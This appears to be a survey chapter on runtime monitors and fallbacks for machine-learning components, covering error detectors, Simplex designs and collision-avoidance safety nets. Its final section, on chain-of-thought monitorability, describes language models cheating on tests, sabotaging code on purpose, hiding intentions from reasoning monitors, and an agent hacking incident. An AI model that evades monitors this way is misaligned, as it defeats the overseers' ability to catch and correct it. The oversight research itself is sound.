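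The detector alone found 64.3% of the people in the test photographs. With the monitor set to reject 5% of the images in which the detector missed nobody, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three other monitors that used only the detector's features reached about 65%. Part of the gain may come from rejecting images of crowds, where a detector is likely to miss somebody.

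The advantage mostly disappeared on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and images of bad weather. On these, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in accepted images, compared with 32.8% with a distance-based monitor. Zimmermann and colleagues describe their margins over such methods as large, but that description fits the results on ordinary photographs much better than these.

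### Distance from the training data

Some monitors raise an alarm when an input is too far from the training data. Most of them measure this distance using the values in one of the network's inner layers, which are usually similar for similar objects. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide because moving an object slightly changes thousands of pixels.

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores these lists for the training images and measures the distance from a new input's list to, say, the fifth-closest stored list. A Mahalanobis monitor stores only the average and spread of each class and measures how unusual the input is for the closest class. It uses less memory, but it treats each class as a single, roughly oval cloud.

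Distance monitors can also work on the image without using the network. Dario and colleagues measured brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). Their monitor raises an alarm if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images. This method is easy to understand, but an image can have ordinary values for all four and still show something that was not in the training images.

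### Boxes around internal activations

A box monitor records the range of values that each neuron in a layer produces on the training examples. Suppose that on correctly recognised cats, one neuron ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and another from 1.0 to 1.5. If the network classifies a new image as a cat but the second neuron's value is 2.1, the input lies outside the box and the monitor raises an alarm. *Outside the Box* (2019) introduced the method and found that it was effective on new kinds of object and needed little computation, since it only compares numbers with stored limits.

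A single box can contain large regions with no training examples, so engineers usually divide each class into clusters and draw a smaller box around each. Leaving out the training examples that the network gets wrong also helps. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that one classifier got only 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, but that such images tend to be outliers and can stretch the boxes a lot. Across 54 test scenarios, removing them raised the average share of errors the monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

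Other monitors learn which activation patterns precede a mistake. Yatbaz and colleagues summarised each lidar frame with 3,200 statistics of the detector's activations, such as each channel's average and maximum, and trained a small network to predict misses from them. The early and middle layers were the most informative.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a stricter use of activations. It first identifies the meaningful internal features that the output layer relies on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system should discard the prediction, even if the image looks normal and the output has high confidence.

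### Consistency over time and between sensors

The consistency checks in the previous section depend on knowledge of the application, such as which shapes a detector's boxes can have. Checks between sensors also need extra hardware, which Yatbaz and colleagues note is not always affordable in production cars.

Their own monitor also uses time, but it tracks how the activations change over four frames, or 1.5 seconds, rather than testing a rule. Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 68.6% to 70.4%. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor gave false alarms on 76% of the good frames, down from 82%.

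The improvement is real but small. The test contained 6,019 frames, and the detector missed at least one road user in 918 of them. If the monitor catches 90% of these, it misses about 92, or 1.5% of all frames. It also wrongly rejects about 3,275 good frames, or 54% of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a supporting signal that takes little computation, and do not suggest that it could assure safety alone.

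*RESCUE* (2026) examines how many false alarms are acceptable when monitoring a robot, given the burden of each interruption. One of its monitors tracks how long a robot has gone without making progress. With one control model, the monitor caught 88% of failures and raised a false alarm in 7.25% of successful runs, but acting on the alarms was worthwhile only if the false alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. With another model, it caught 52% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 7.04%, against a break-even rate of 0.45%. The engineers had aimed for 5%, a common target in research, but that would have been too high in both cases.

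### Benchmarks of unfamiliar inputs

Most published comparisons measure how well monitors recognise out-of-distribution inputs. The largest, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), tested about 40 methods on image classifiers by mixing ordinary test images with images of classes the network had never learned. "Near" images resemble the training data, while "far" ones, such as textures or handwritten digits for a classifier of animals and vehicles, are easier to recognise. The table gives the AUROC of five methods that need no retraining. ReAct caps unusually high activations before computing the scores, and ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer.

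| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

No method is best on every dataset. ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so a supplier cannot choose a monitor from its results on someone else's data. Progress on near images has also been slow. On ImageNet, ASH is ten points ahead of softmax for far images but only two points ahead for near ones.

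Zhang and colleagues then added images of familiar objects in an unfamiliar form, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which a monitor should accept. The monitors often flagged these objects as unknown. The AUROC of most methods on near ImageNet images fell by more than ten points, and softmax's fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

### Is unfamiliarity the right target?

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors, because unfamiliarity is only an indirect sign of them. An alarm on an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly reduces availability without preventing an error.

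It is also unclear when an input counts as unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar images in this series is arbitrary, but anyone with the labels can check whether each answer was right.

To measure the difference, they used the known origin of each test image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, every alarm was justified because the classifier could not have answered correctly. But in more than half of these tests, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the classifier's errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and also rejected many correct answers in those tests.

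The 7% probably understates the problem, because these tests contain a far larger share of unfamiliar images than most systems would meet in use. For example, a classifier that gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong makes 10,630 errors on 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, since every unfamiliar image counts as an error. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of those errors. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 unfamiliar ones, the classifier makes 730 errors and the same detector catches 14%.

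Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the goal is to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors and got different rankings for the two goals. The box monitor caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way at catching unfamiliar images. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022) compared confidence scores across many causes of failure in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* and found that plain softmax was the best overall. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, no advanced method consistently beat softmax either. Years of work on unfamiliar inputs have therefore done little to improve how well monitors catch a classifier's errors.

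Unfamiliar inputs still matter when testing a monitor, because networks tend to make more errors on them. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in the tests and scoring the monitor on how well it catches the network's errors. However, these tests cover only the kinds of unfamiliar input that somebody thought to include.

### Can a monitor learn what is unfamiliar?

A monitor for unfamiliar inputs usually has to learn from familiar ones alone. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies when this can work. It defines detection as learnable if some training method gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error rate, given enough familiar examples. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the engineers consider possible.

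Let α be the share of future inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be learnable only if

min *R*<sub>α</sub> = (1 − α) · min *R*<sub>in</sub> + α · min *R*<sub>out</sub>

where *R*<sub>in</sub> is a rule's error rate on familiar inputs, *R*<sub>out</sub> its error rate on unfamiliar ones, and *R*<sub>α</sub> its error rate on the mixture. Each minimum is the lowest rate that any available rule can achieve (strictly, the lowest it can approach). In other words, a single rule must be able to do as well as possible on both groups at once.

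The condition fails when the two groups overlap. Suppose half of the familiar inputs are indistinguishable from half of the unfamiliar ones. If 10% of future inputs are unfamiliar, the best rule accepts the ambiguous inputs and misclassifies 5% of all inputs. If 90% are unfamiliar, the best rule rejects the ambiguous inputs and also misclassifies 5%. The familiar examples contain no information about which case will arise, and a rule that accepts the ambiguous inputs misclassifies 45% of all inputs in the second case. The right-hand side of the equation is zero here, because accepting everything makes no mistakes on familiar inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unfamiliar ones.

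Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap, because the examples do not show where the familiar region ends. Fang and colleagues prove that, without overlap, detection with fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the theorem gives little practical reassurance. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar limits for the AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

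*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable under the stronger assumption that a gap of at least τ separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones. A nearest-neighbour monitor can then accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This monitor is guaranteed never to accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

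The number of examples needed can be enormous. If the familiar region is ten times as wide as τ, covering it takes roughly ten examples in one dimension, 100 in two and 10<sup>*d*</sup> in *d* dimensions. Nobody can check the gap from familiar data alone. A gap is plausible between photographs of animals and handwritten digits, but much less plausible between images of a runway and a taxiway.

These theorems rule out a universal detector, but they do not determine how well a particular detector will work on a particular camera. They also concern detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. For familiar inputs, engineers can collect labelled examples of the network's mistakes and train a monitor on them, as Yatbaz and colleagues and Zimmermann and colleagues did. The theorems do not prevent such a monitor from working, but the results on cartoons and sketches show that it can quickly lose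 its value on other kinds of images.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Since monitors look for different things, engineers can combine them. Dario and colleagues did this for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, much like the imaginary detector in the first section. They trained the network on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that matched the true one too loosely.

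One monitor uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that the aircraft is within the approach path the detector was designed for. A second checks the four image properties described above, and the third is a box monitor on the network's activations. The last column of the table shows the undetected errors divided by the share of images that the monitors accept.

| Monitors | Undetected errors | Correct outputs rejected | Errors among accepted images |
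|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Boxes | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and boxes | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors together catch about half of the errors and that their gains nearly add up. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left 12.0% undetected errors, not much worse than the monitors' 10.5%. Of the outputs the monitors accept, 17.7% are still wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

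Some of the position monitor's false alarms should not count against it, because they occur on images outside the detector's domain, where the detector is not meant to work. Testing only on images within the domain would give a fairer figure for lost availability. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability is too low for safety-critical use.

The box monitor caught only a fifth of the errors on the runway images, far below the 77% average in the tests by Guérin and colleagues. The tests differ in both their tasks and their errors. Guérin and colleagues added many new, altered or attacked images, while most of the runway images were fairly ordinary.

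Dario and colleagues also tested the monitors on images damaged with blur, fog, noise and excess brightness. In medium fog, the network was wrong on 26.1% of images. The image monitor reduced undetected errors to 6.2%, but it also rejected 58.7% of all images even though the network's outputs were correct. The box monitor wrongly rejected only 8.6% of images, but it reduced undetected errors only to 20.4%. Under the strongest noise, the network failed on 81.6% of images and the box monitor missed nearly all of these failures, probably because the noise also disturbed the activations it relies on. The image monitor missed none, because it rejected every image. Rejecting every image was reasonable under such heavy noise, but the image monitor also rejected 99.8% of images under the weakest noise, when the network was still right about two-thirds of the time.

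## Can the monitor and fallback be proved safe instead of the learned component?

Engineers can prove that a system stays safe whatever its learned component does, if a trusted fallback can always take over in time and the monitor receives the true state of the system. The second condition is usually harder to meet. For example, a monitor that relies on the same camera as the learned component can fail to detect the same pedestrian.

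### The Simplex architecture

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form of this design, the Simplex architecture. The learned component proposes an action, and a simple fallback continuously computes a safe alternative. A monitor checks whether the system is about to cross a safety boundary, and a switch sends one of the two actions to the machine. The safety proof does not depend on how the learned component works, so engineers can retrain the component without repeating the proof.

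Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at speed *v*, at a distance *d*, and its brakes can slow it at a rate *a*. It can still stop in time if

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the car within the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still prevent a crash.

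### What has to be proved

The monitor must allow for what the learned component might do between checks. If the monitor checks the car ten times a second, the learned component might accelerate for a tenth of a second before the next check. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would travel 2.0 metres in that time and then need 41.2 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the brakes if the car is closer than about 43.2 metres, not 40.

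The fallback must keep the system safe from every state in which it may take over. For a car and a wall, the formula describes all these states. For more complicated machines, engineers often cannot find such a formula, so the monitor simulates the fallback from the current state. It checks that the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a simulation checks only separate moments along the path, and that long predictions are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

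Suppose the system starts in the safe set, and the monitor lets the learned component act only if every state the system could reach before the next check is also in that set. Otherwise, the fallback acts and keeps the system in the safe set. The system therefore never leaves the safe set.

The switch must also work, even when other parts fail. Auto GCAS, a system that stops fighter jets from hitting the ground, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. With a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Such systems therefore check that their components are still sending signals with plausible values. Engineers cannot keep adding monitors to check other monitors, so advocates of Simplex keep the switching logic simple enough to verify by conventional means.

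ASTM F3269, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, uses the same approach. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the monitor, the switch and the fallback are verified instead of the advanced controller, because nobody can verify that controller to current certification standards. The standard also allows several fallbacks, such as one each for avoiding other aircraft, the ground and forbidden airspace. If two are needed at once, they may conflict, and how best to combine them is still a research question.

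### Filters and shields

A Simplex switch can be abrupt, and a car that intervenes only with full braking is unpleasant to ride in. A gentler design uses a filter that replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the learned component outputs an acceleration of 3 and the highest safe value is 1, the filter sends 1. This takes more computation, because the filter has to solve a small optimisation problem each time.

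In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, researchers call such a safeguard a shield. It can be active during training. If a warehouse robot tries to drive into a shelf while exploring, the shield substitutes a safe action. The robot may then never learn to avoid shelves by itself, because it never experiences a crash. Trainers can penalise the robot for each intervention, but the safety proof still depends on keeping the shield in place after training.

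### A rescue over Arizona

In the most detailed flight evidence that Hobbs and colleagues give, the unproved component is a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

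The designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. They expected pilots to switch off a system that got in the way, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably be enough. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover.

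The rescue shows that a simple fallback can work in service. It is weaker evidence that one would work with a neural network, because a pilot rarely flies at the ground, whereas a badly trained network might constantly approach the safety boundary.

### The hybrid collision-avoidance system

The ACAS Xu networks described earlier compress large tables of advice but do not always match them. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) keep the networks and add a "safety net" containing the parts of the original tables where the networks might be wrong.

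They divide the possible encounters into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table gives at one of the corners. If the proof fails, the box goes into the safety net. In flight, a check module looks up the encounter's box and uses the stored part of the table if the box is in the safety net, or the network if it is not. Unlike the monitors in the previous section, the module does not have to estimate whether the network is wrong, because the verifier checked each box before the flight.

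A fast, incomplete verifier took about 15 minutes to check 304,000 boxes, with both aircraft at fixed speeds. Complete verifiers then spent 48 to 63 hours on the boxes it had left undecided. Covering all speeds would take 121 times as many boxes, or about 37 million. Damour and colleagues justified the fixed speeds by saying that they are the worst case "most of the time", which does not prove safety at other speeds.

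*Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) organises the evidence for ACAS Xu as an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its support. The central argument for the hybrid is that the table is the specification, so proving agreement with the table verifies the system against its requirements.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built hybrids for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every entry in the tables and stored the correct advice for each entry that a network got wrong. The table compares their results with those of the earlier design.

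| Hybrid | Networks | Safety net | Inputs on which the networks agree with the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damour and colleagues, equal layers | 122 MB | 162 kB | 95.4% |
| Damour and colleagues, narrowing layers | 218 MB | 39 kB | 95.8% |
| Christensen and colleagues, turns | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 99.65% |
| Christensen and colleagues, climbs and descents | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 97.77% |

The 122 MB figure is hard to explain, because 45 networks of that shape should need only about 2.4 MB. Even so, all four hybrids are far smaller than the 4 GiB that the full tables need, and would fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory.

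### Are the networks needed at all?

The comparison with 4 GiB overstates how much memory the newer hybrids save, because the simplified systems have much smaller tables. The table for turns has 2.15 million entries, so storing one byte of advice for each would take 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of the hybrid. The table for climbs and descents has 36.5 million entries, which would take 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce their larger hybrid to about 20 MiB, but engineers could also compress the plain table.

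This hybrid's guarantee holds only at the table's entries, and in flight the system rounds each encounter to the nearest entry before it consults the network or the safety net. The plain table would therefore give the same answers. Damour and colleagues' proofs also cover everything between the entries, but where the entries at the corners of a box give different advice, the network may give any of those answers.

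Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compress the full tables without any networks. A binary decision diagram represents a table as a series of yes-or-no tests on the input and stores repeated parts only once. This shrinks each of the five tables from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB without changing the advice for any entry. They cite at least 65 MB per table for a network with a safety net. The diagrams store only the advice and not the scores behind it, so they cannot handle encounters with several aircraft at once. Christensen and colleagues' networks have the same limitation because they learned only which advice to choose.

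Boniol and colleagues also tested five of the original networks, which agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of the situations that need no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that do. A hybrid would therefore often need its fallback in dangerous encounters, even if the average agreement is high.

The tables are also open to doubt. Katz and colleagues proved that one network advises a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Boniol and colleagues found that two of the five tables break this rule, so a hybrid that agreed perfectly with the tables would break it too.

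### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

A monitor can also support a proof by checking that the proof's assumptions still hold. The proof that a car can stop in 40 metres assumes good brakes and a dry road. If rain reduces the braking rate from 5 to 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres. A monitor that measures the actual braking rate can detect this, and the system can then keep a larger distance.

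This is harder when the system behaves randomly, because a single bad step proves nothing. Proofs about such systems often use a supermartingale certificate, a function *f* that gives each state a number whose expected value falls at every step:

expected *f*(next state) − *f*(current state) ≤ −*c*

If *f* is never negative and *c* is positive, the system must eventually reach its goal. Related certificates bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

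*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves 0.01 towards its target with probability 75% and otherwise slips back by the same distance. If *f* is the distance to the target, its expected change is −0.005 per step, so the robot will reach the target. On a steep slope the robot may slip more often, and then the proof no longer applies.

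Their monitor tests the assumption by placing imaginary bets on the robot slipping. It starts with a wealth of 1 and can, for example, multiply this by 1.375 after each slip and by 0.875 after each step forward. If the robot slips 25% of the time, as assumed, the wealth stays the same on average:

0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1

The wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the robot runs, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false. By contrast, false alarms build up over time in a monitor with a fixed error rate per image. If the robot slips on every second step, the wealth reaches 20 after about 33 steps.

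The monitor has no comparable guarantee that it will detect a violation. In simulations of a heated building that lost 8% of its heating, the best version detected the problem in all 50 runs, but typically after 3,043 observations. Two simpler versions never detected it. When a controller lost 5% of its feedback, every step violated the assumption, yet no version raised an alarm in more than 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% loss, all versions detected every case. A long period without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the proof still holds, and an alarm may come too late for a fallback to help.

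An alarm also does not mean that the system will fail. If the robot slips 30% of the time, it violates the proof's assumption but still moves towards its target on average. Engineers could use a smaller *c* to prove a weaker claim, such as a later arrival time.

### A guarantee for the monitored system

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) propose that statistical guarantees should apply to a network together with its monitor. They argue that a network alone cannot achieve the required reliability because attackers find its failures too easily, but that a monitor can reject inputs on which the network is likely to fail.

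Bensalem and colleagues' monitor extends the box monitors described earlier. It draws some boxes around activations from correct decisions and others around activations from mistakes, and accepts an output only if its activations fall in a box of correct decisions. One statistical bound limits the error rate within each box, and another limits how often the monitor wrongly determines whether a new input belongs to a box it can classify confidently. They leave combining these bounds to future work.

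The bounds for individual boxes need a lot of data. Under the testing formula from the section on statistics, a box with 30 independent examples and no mistakes supports only the claim that its error rate is below about 10%. Engineers can test the whole system more directly by counting only the wrong outputs that raise no alarm. The same formula then gives an upper bound on the rate of undetected errors, even if the network alone makes many more mistakes.

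As with any monitor, the guarantee has to come with a figure for lost availability, and somebody still has to show that the fallback is safe.

### When no fallback is safe

A car can usually stop, but stopping in a tunnel or on a railway crossing may be more dangerous than driving on. An aeroplane can circle only while it has fuel and working controls. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre.

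The fallback does not have to do the learned component's job, which makes it easier to prove safe. If a runway detector fails, the pilot can abandon the approach and climb away without a second detector. This does not help when people need the answer itself. If a network reads medical scans, the fallback is a doctor, whose judgement nobody can prove correct.

### False alarms and rapid switching

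Suppose a monitor checks a car ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks. It would then interrupt the drive about every 17 minutes. If the car made an emergency stop each time, and one stop in 10,000 led to a rear-end collision, the fallback would cause a collision about every 2,800 hours of driving.

The system can also switch back and forth between the learned component and the fallback. The learned component drives the car up to the safety boundary, the fallback brakes, and the learned component accelerates again as soon as it regains control. This wears out the machinery and can interrupt its work. Engineers can make the fallback keep control until some further condition holds, as Auto GCAS does until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. They can also avoid the problem by using a filter that gradually adjusts commands. Neither remedy makes a learned component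 useful if it constantly proposes unsafe actions.

### Shared causes of failure

The proofs for cars and aircraft assume that the monitor has accurate positions and speeds. If it gets them from the learned component, or from the same sensors, the two can fail together. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate monitor overlooks one in 100 of those misses. Together they miss one in 100,000. But if half of the detector's misses happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, they miss about one in 2,000, about 50 times as many.

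According to Bensalem and colleagues, a single error rate for the perception component is enough if failures in perception are unrelated to failures elsewhere. If they are related, the analysis has to consider individual inputs, which is much more work.

The hybrid collision-avoidance system has the same weakness. Its networks and safety net both use the other aircraft's reported position. If that position is wrong, the safety net can give the wrong advice even though it matches the table exactly.

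Engineers can allow for limited measurement errors. If a camera reports a wall at 45 metres and may be wrong by up to 3 metres, the monitor brakes as if the wall were at 42 metres. The proof remains valid as long as the error stays within this limit. It does not cover a pedestrian the camera misses, because there is then no distance to correct. A separate sensor such as radar can help, but evidence that it will not fail at the same time as the camera has to come from testing.

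## Does a language model's written reasoning make it monitorable?

A language model's written reasoning makes it monitorable mainly on tasks that are too hard for it to do without writing. On easier tasks, a model can misbehave and leave no trace in the text. The range of such tasks grew quickly in 2026. Without writing down any intermediate steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve about half of the competition problems that take a person around 31 minutes. Its predecessor reached that success rate only on problems that take a person under four minutes.

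### Monitoring without a specification

The monitors in the earlier sections compare a system with something definite, such as a minimum altitude, a second sensor or a table of correct advice. A general-purpose language model might write a program, answer a medical question and book a flight, and no specification covers all three. For these models, researchers now use "monitorability" to mean how likely a monitor is to catch misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines it this way in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Its companion page, *Technical primer* (2026), has a wider definition that also covers ordinary mistakes, and so is closer to the one in the first section.

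The monitor is usually a second language model that judges whether the first model's conduct fits a description of misbehaviour written in ordinary language. This requires no formal specification, but the monitor is also a learned system, and nobody can prove that its judgements are right.

The approach is promising because many models write a chain of thought, which is text they produce while working towards an answer. Suppose two coding agents each deliver a program with the same fault, one through an honest mistake and the other by doing poor work on purpose. Their actions are identical, so a monitor that checks only actions cannot distinguish them, but their written reasoning may differ.

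### The case for reading the reasoning

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make the best-known case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. They work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and several other organisations, which rarely publish together. They argue that AI systems that reason in human language offer a unique opportunity, because monitors can read the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. They concede that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and recommend the method only alongside others.

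There are two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. First, a standard language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited sequence of steps before it produces the next one. A longer calculation has to pass through the text already written. Second, Google DeepMind's safety team explains in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that models tend to reason in language people can understand because they first learned from human writing.

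The most important practical example is a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would probably have caught the activity. The incident therefore supports chain-of-thought monitoring only as far as one trusts OpenAI's judgement.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity fragile because neither reason is guaranteed to last. A developer could build a model that reasons in internal states without writing the reasoning down. A more capable model needs fewer written steps for the same task. Training can also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing "I will cheat on this test", it may learn to omit the sentence and still cheat. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

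### How researchers score monitorability

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the most widely used measure in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). A model performs a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and a grader with the correct answer marks the monitor. There are three kinds of test, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes along with results for its own model:

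- In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the hint influenced the answer.
- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

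The score, called g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of other cases that it does not flag. Suppose a hint influenced 40 of 100 answers. The monitor flags 30 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60, so its score is 0.75 × 0.90, or 67.5%. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores 25% on average.

As with the monitors described earlier, the score alone does not show how many false alarms an operator would face when misbehaviour is rare. The 10% false alarm rate in this example would be far too high in practice. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) as serious, so its false alarm rate at that severity level cannot be much higher. The flag rate does not show how many serious cases the monitor missed.

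In intervention tests, nobody can also observe what the same run would have produced without the hint. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly without a hint and 80% with one. At least half of its correct answers with the hint must then be due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses an alternative score from the MonitorBench benchmark, which divides the share of these correct answers that the monitor flags by this minimum. If the monitor flags 30% of them, the score is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

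A monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect score on that measure, so Guan and colleagues' version also counts false alarms. But *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that the researchers want to know which answers the hint caused, while their data show only how often answers changed overall. In the example, a monitor could score 100% on MonitorBench's measure even if it flagged exactly the answers that would have been right without the hint.

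Researchers keep only the problems on which the intervention appears to make a difference, and for some of these the difference will be due to chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies Guan and colleagues' public tests to another developer's model, therefore uses one set of responses to select problems and a second set to compute the score.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. They also found that monitors with access to the reasoning do much better than monitors that see only actions, and OpenAI's later tests gave the same result.

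### Five conditions and five indicators

A score on such a test may not show why monitoring works or fails. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, divide monitorability into five conditions that must all hold, and propose an indicator for each that developers should publish. They also check what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026.

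| Condition | Example of failure | Proposed indicator | Disclosure by the three developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning exists, and the model needs it for complex tasks | The model reasons in internal states | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and to details of the architecture | Partial for all three |
| People can read it | The text drifts into private shorthand | Average legibility on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial for all three |
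| It is faithful to the computation | The text justifies an answer already chosen | Results of several faithfulness tests, before and after the later stages of training | Partial for all three |
| A monitor catches harm | The monitor is too weak | Share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor | Partial for all three |
| It adds something beyond watching actions | Monitors do as well without the text | Difference in detection with and without the text | Full for all three |

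Each condition depends on the ones before it, so when several indicators get worse at once, the one for the earliest condition shows where the problem started. For example, if a model stops writing out its reasoning, legibility and faithfulness no longer matter.

No developer reports all five indicators in full. Davies and Bearman conclude that reporting the complete set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each indicator, but this is true only if partial reports count. The fifth indicator is the only one that any developer discloses fully. A partial report may cover a single method or give summaries instead of the raw text. Google DeepMind, for instance, does not regularly publish faithfulness results in its safety reports, though its researchers have studied faithfulness elsewhere.

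Davies and Bearman chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored themselves and then discussed with about ten other researchers. They leave the choice of test to the developer, partly so that companies cannot train their models to pass a particular one. They acknowledge that this does little to make developers' published figures easier to compare, since developers define legibility and faithfulness differently.

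Outside access to the reasoning matters most, because nobody can check the other four indicators without it. Developers often give users summaries instead, because competitors can use the raw reasoning to train their own models and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. These summaries are an unreliable substitute. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cyber tasks.

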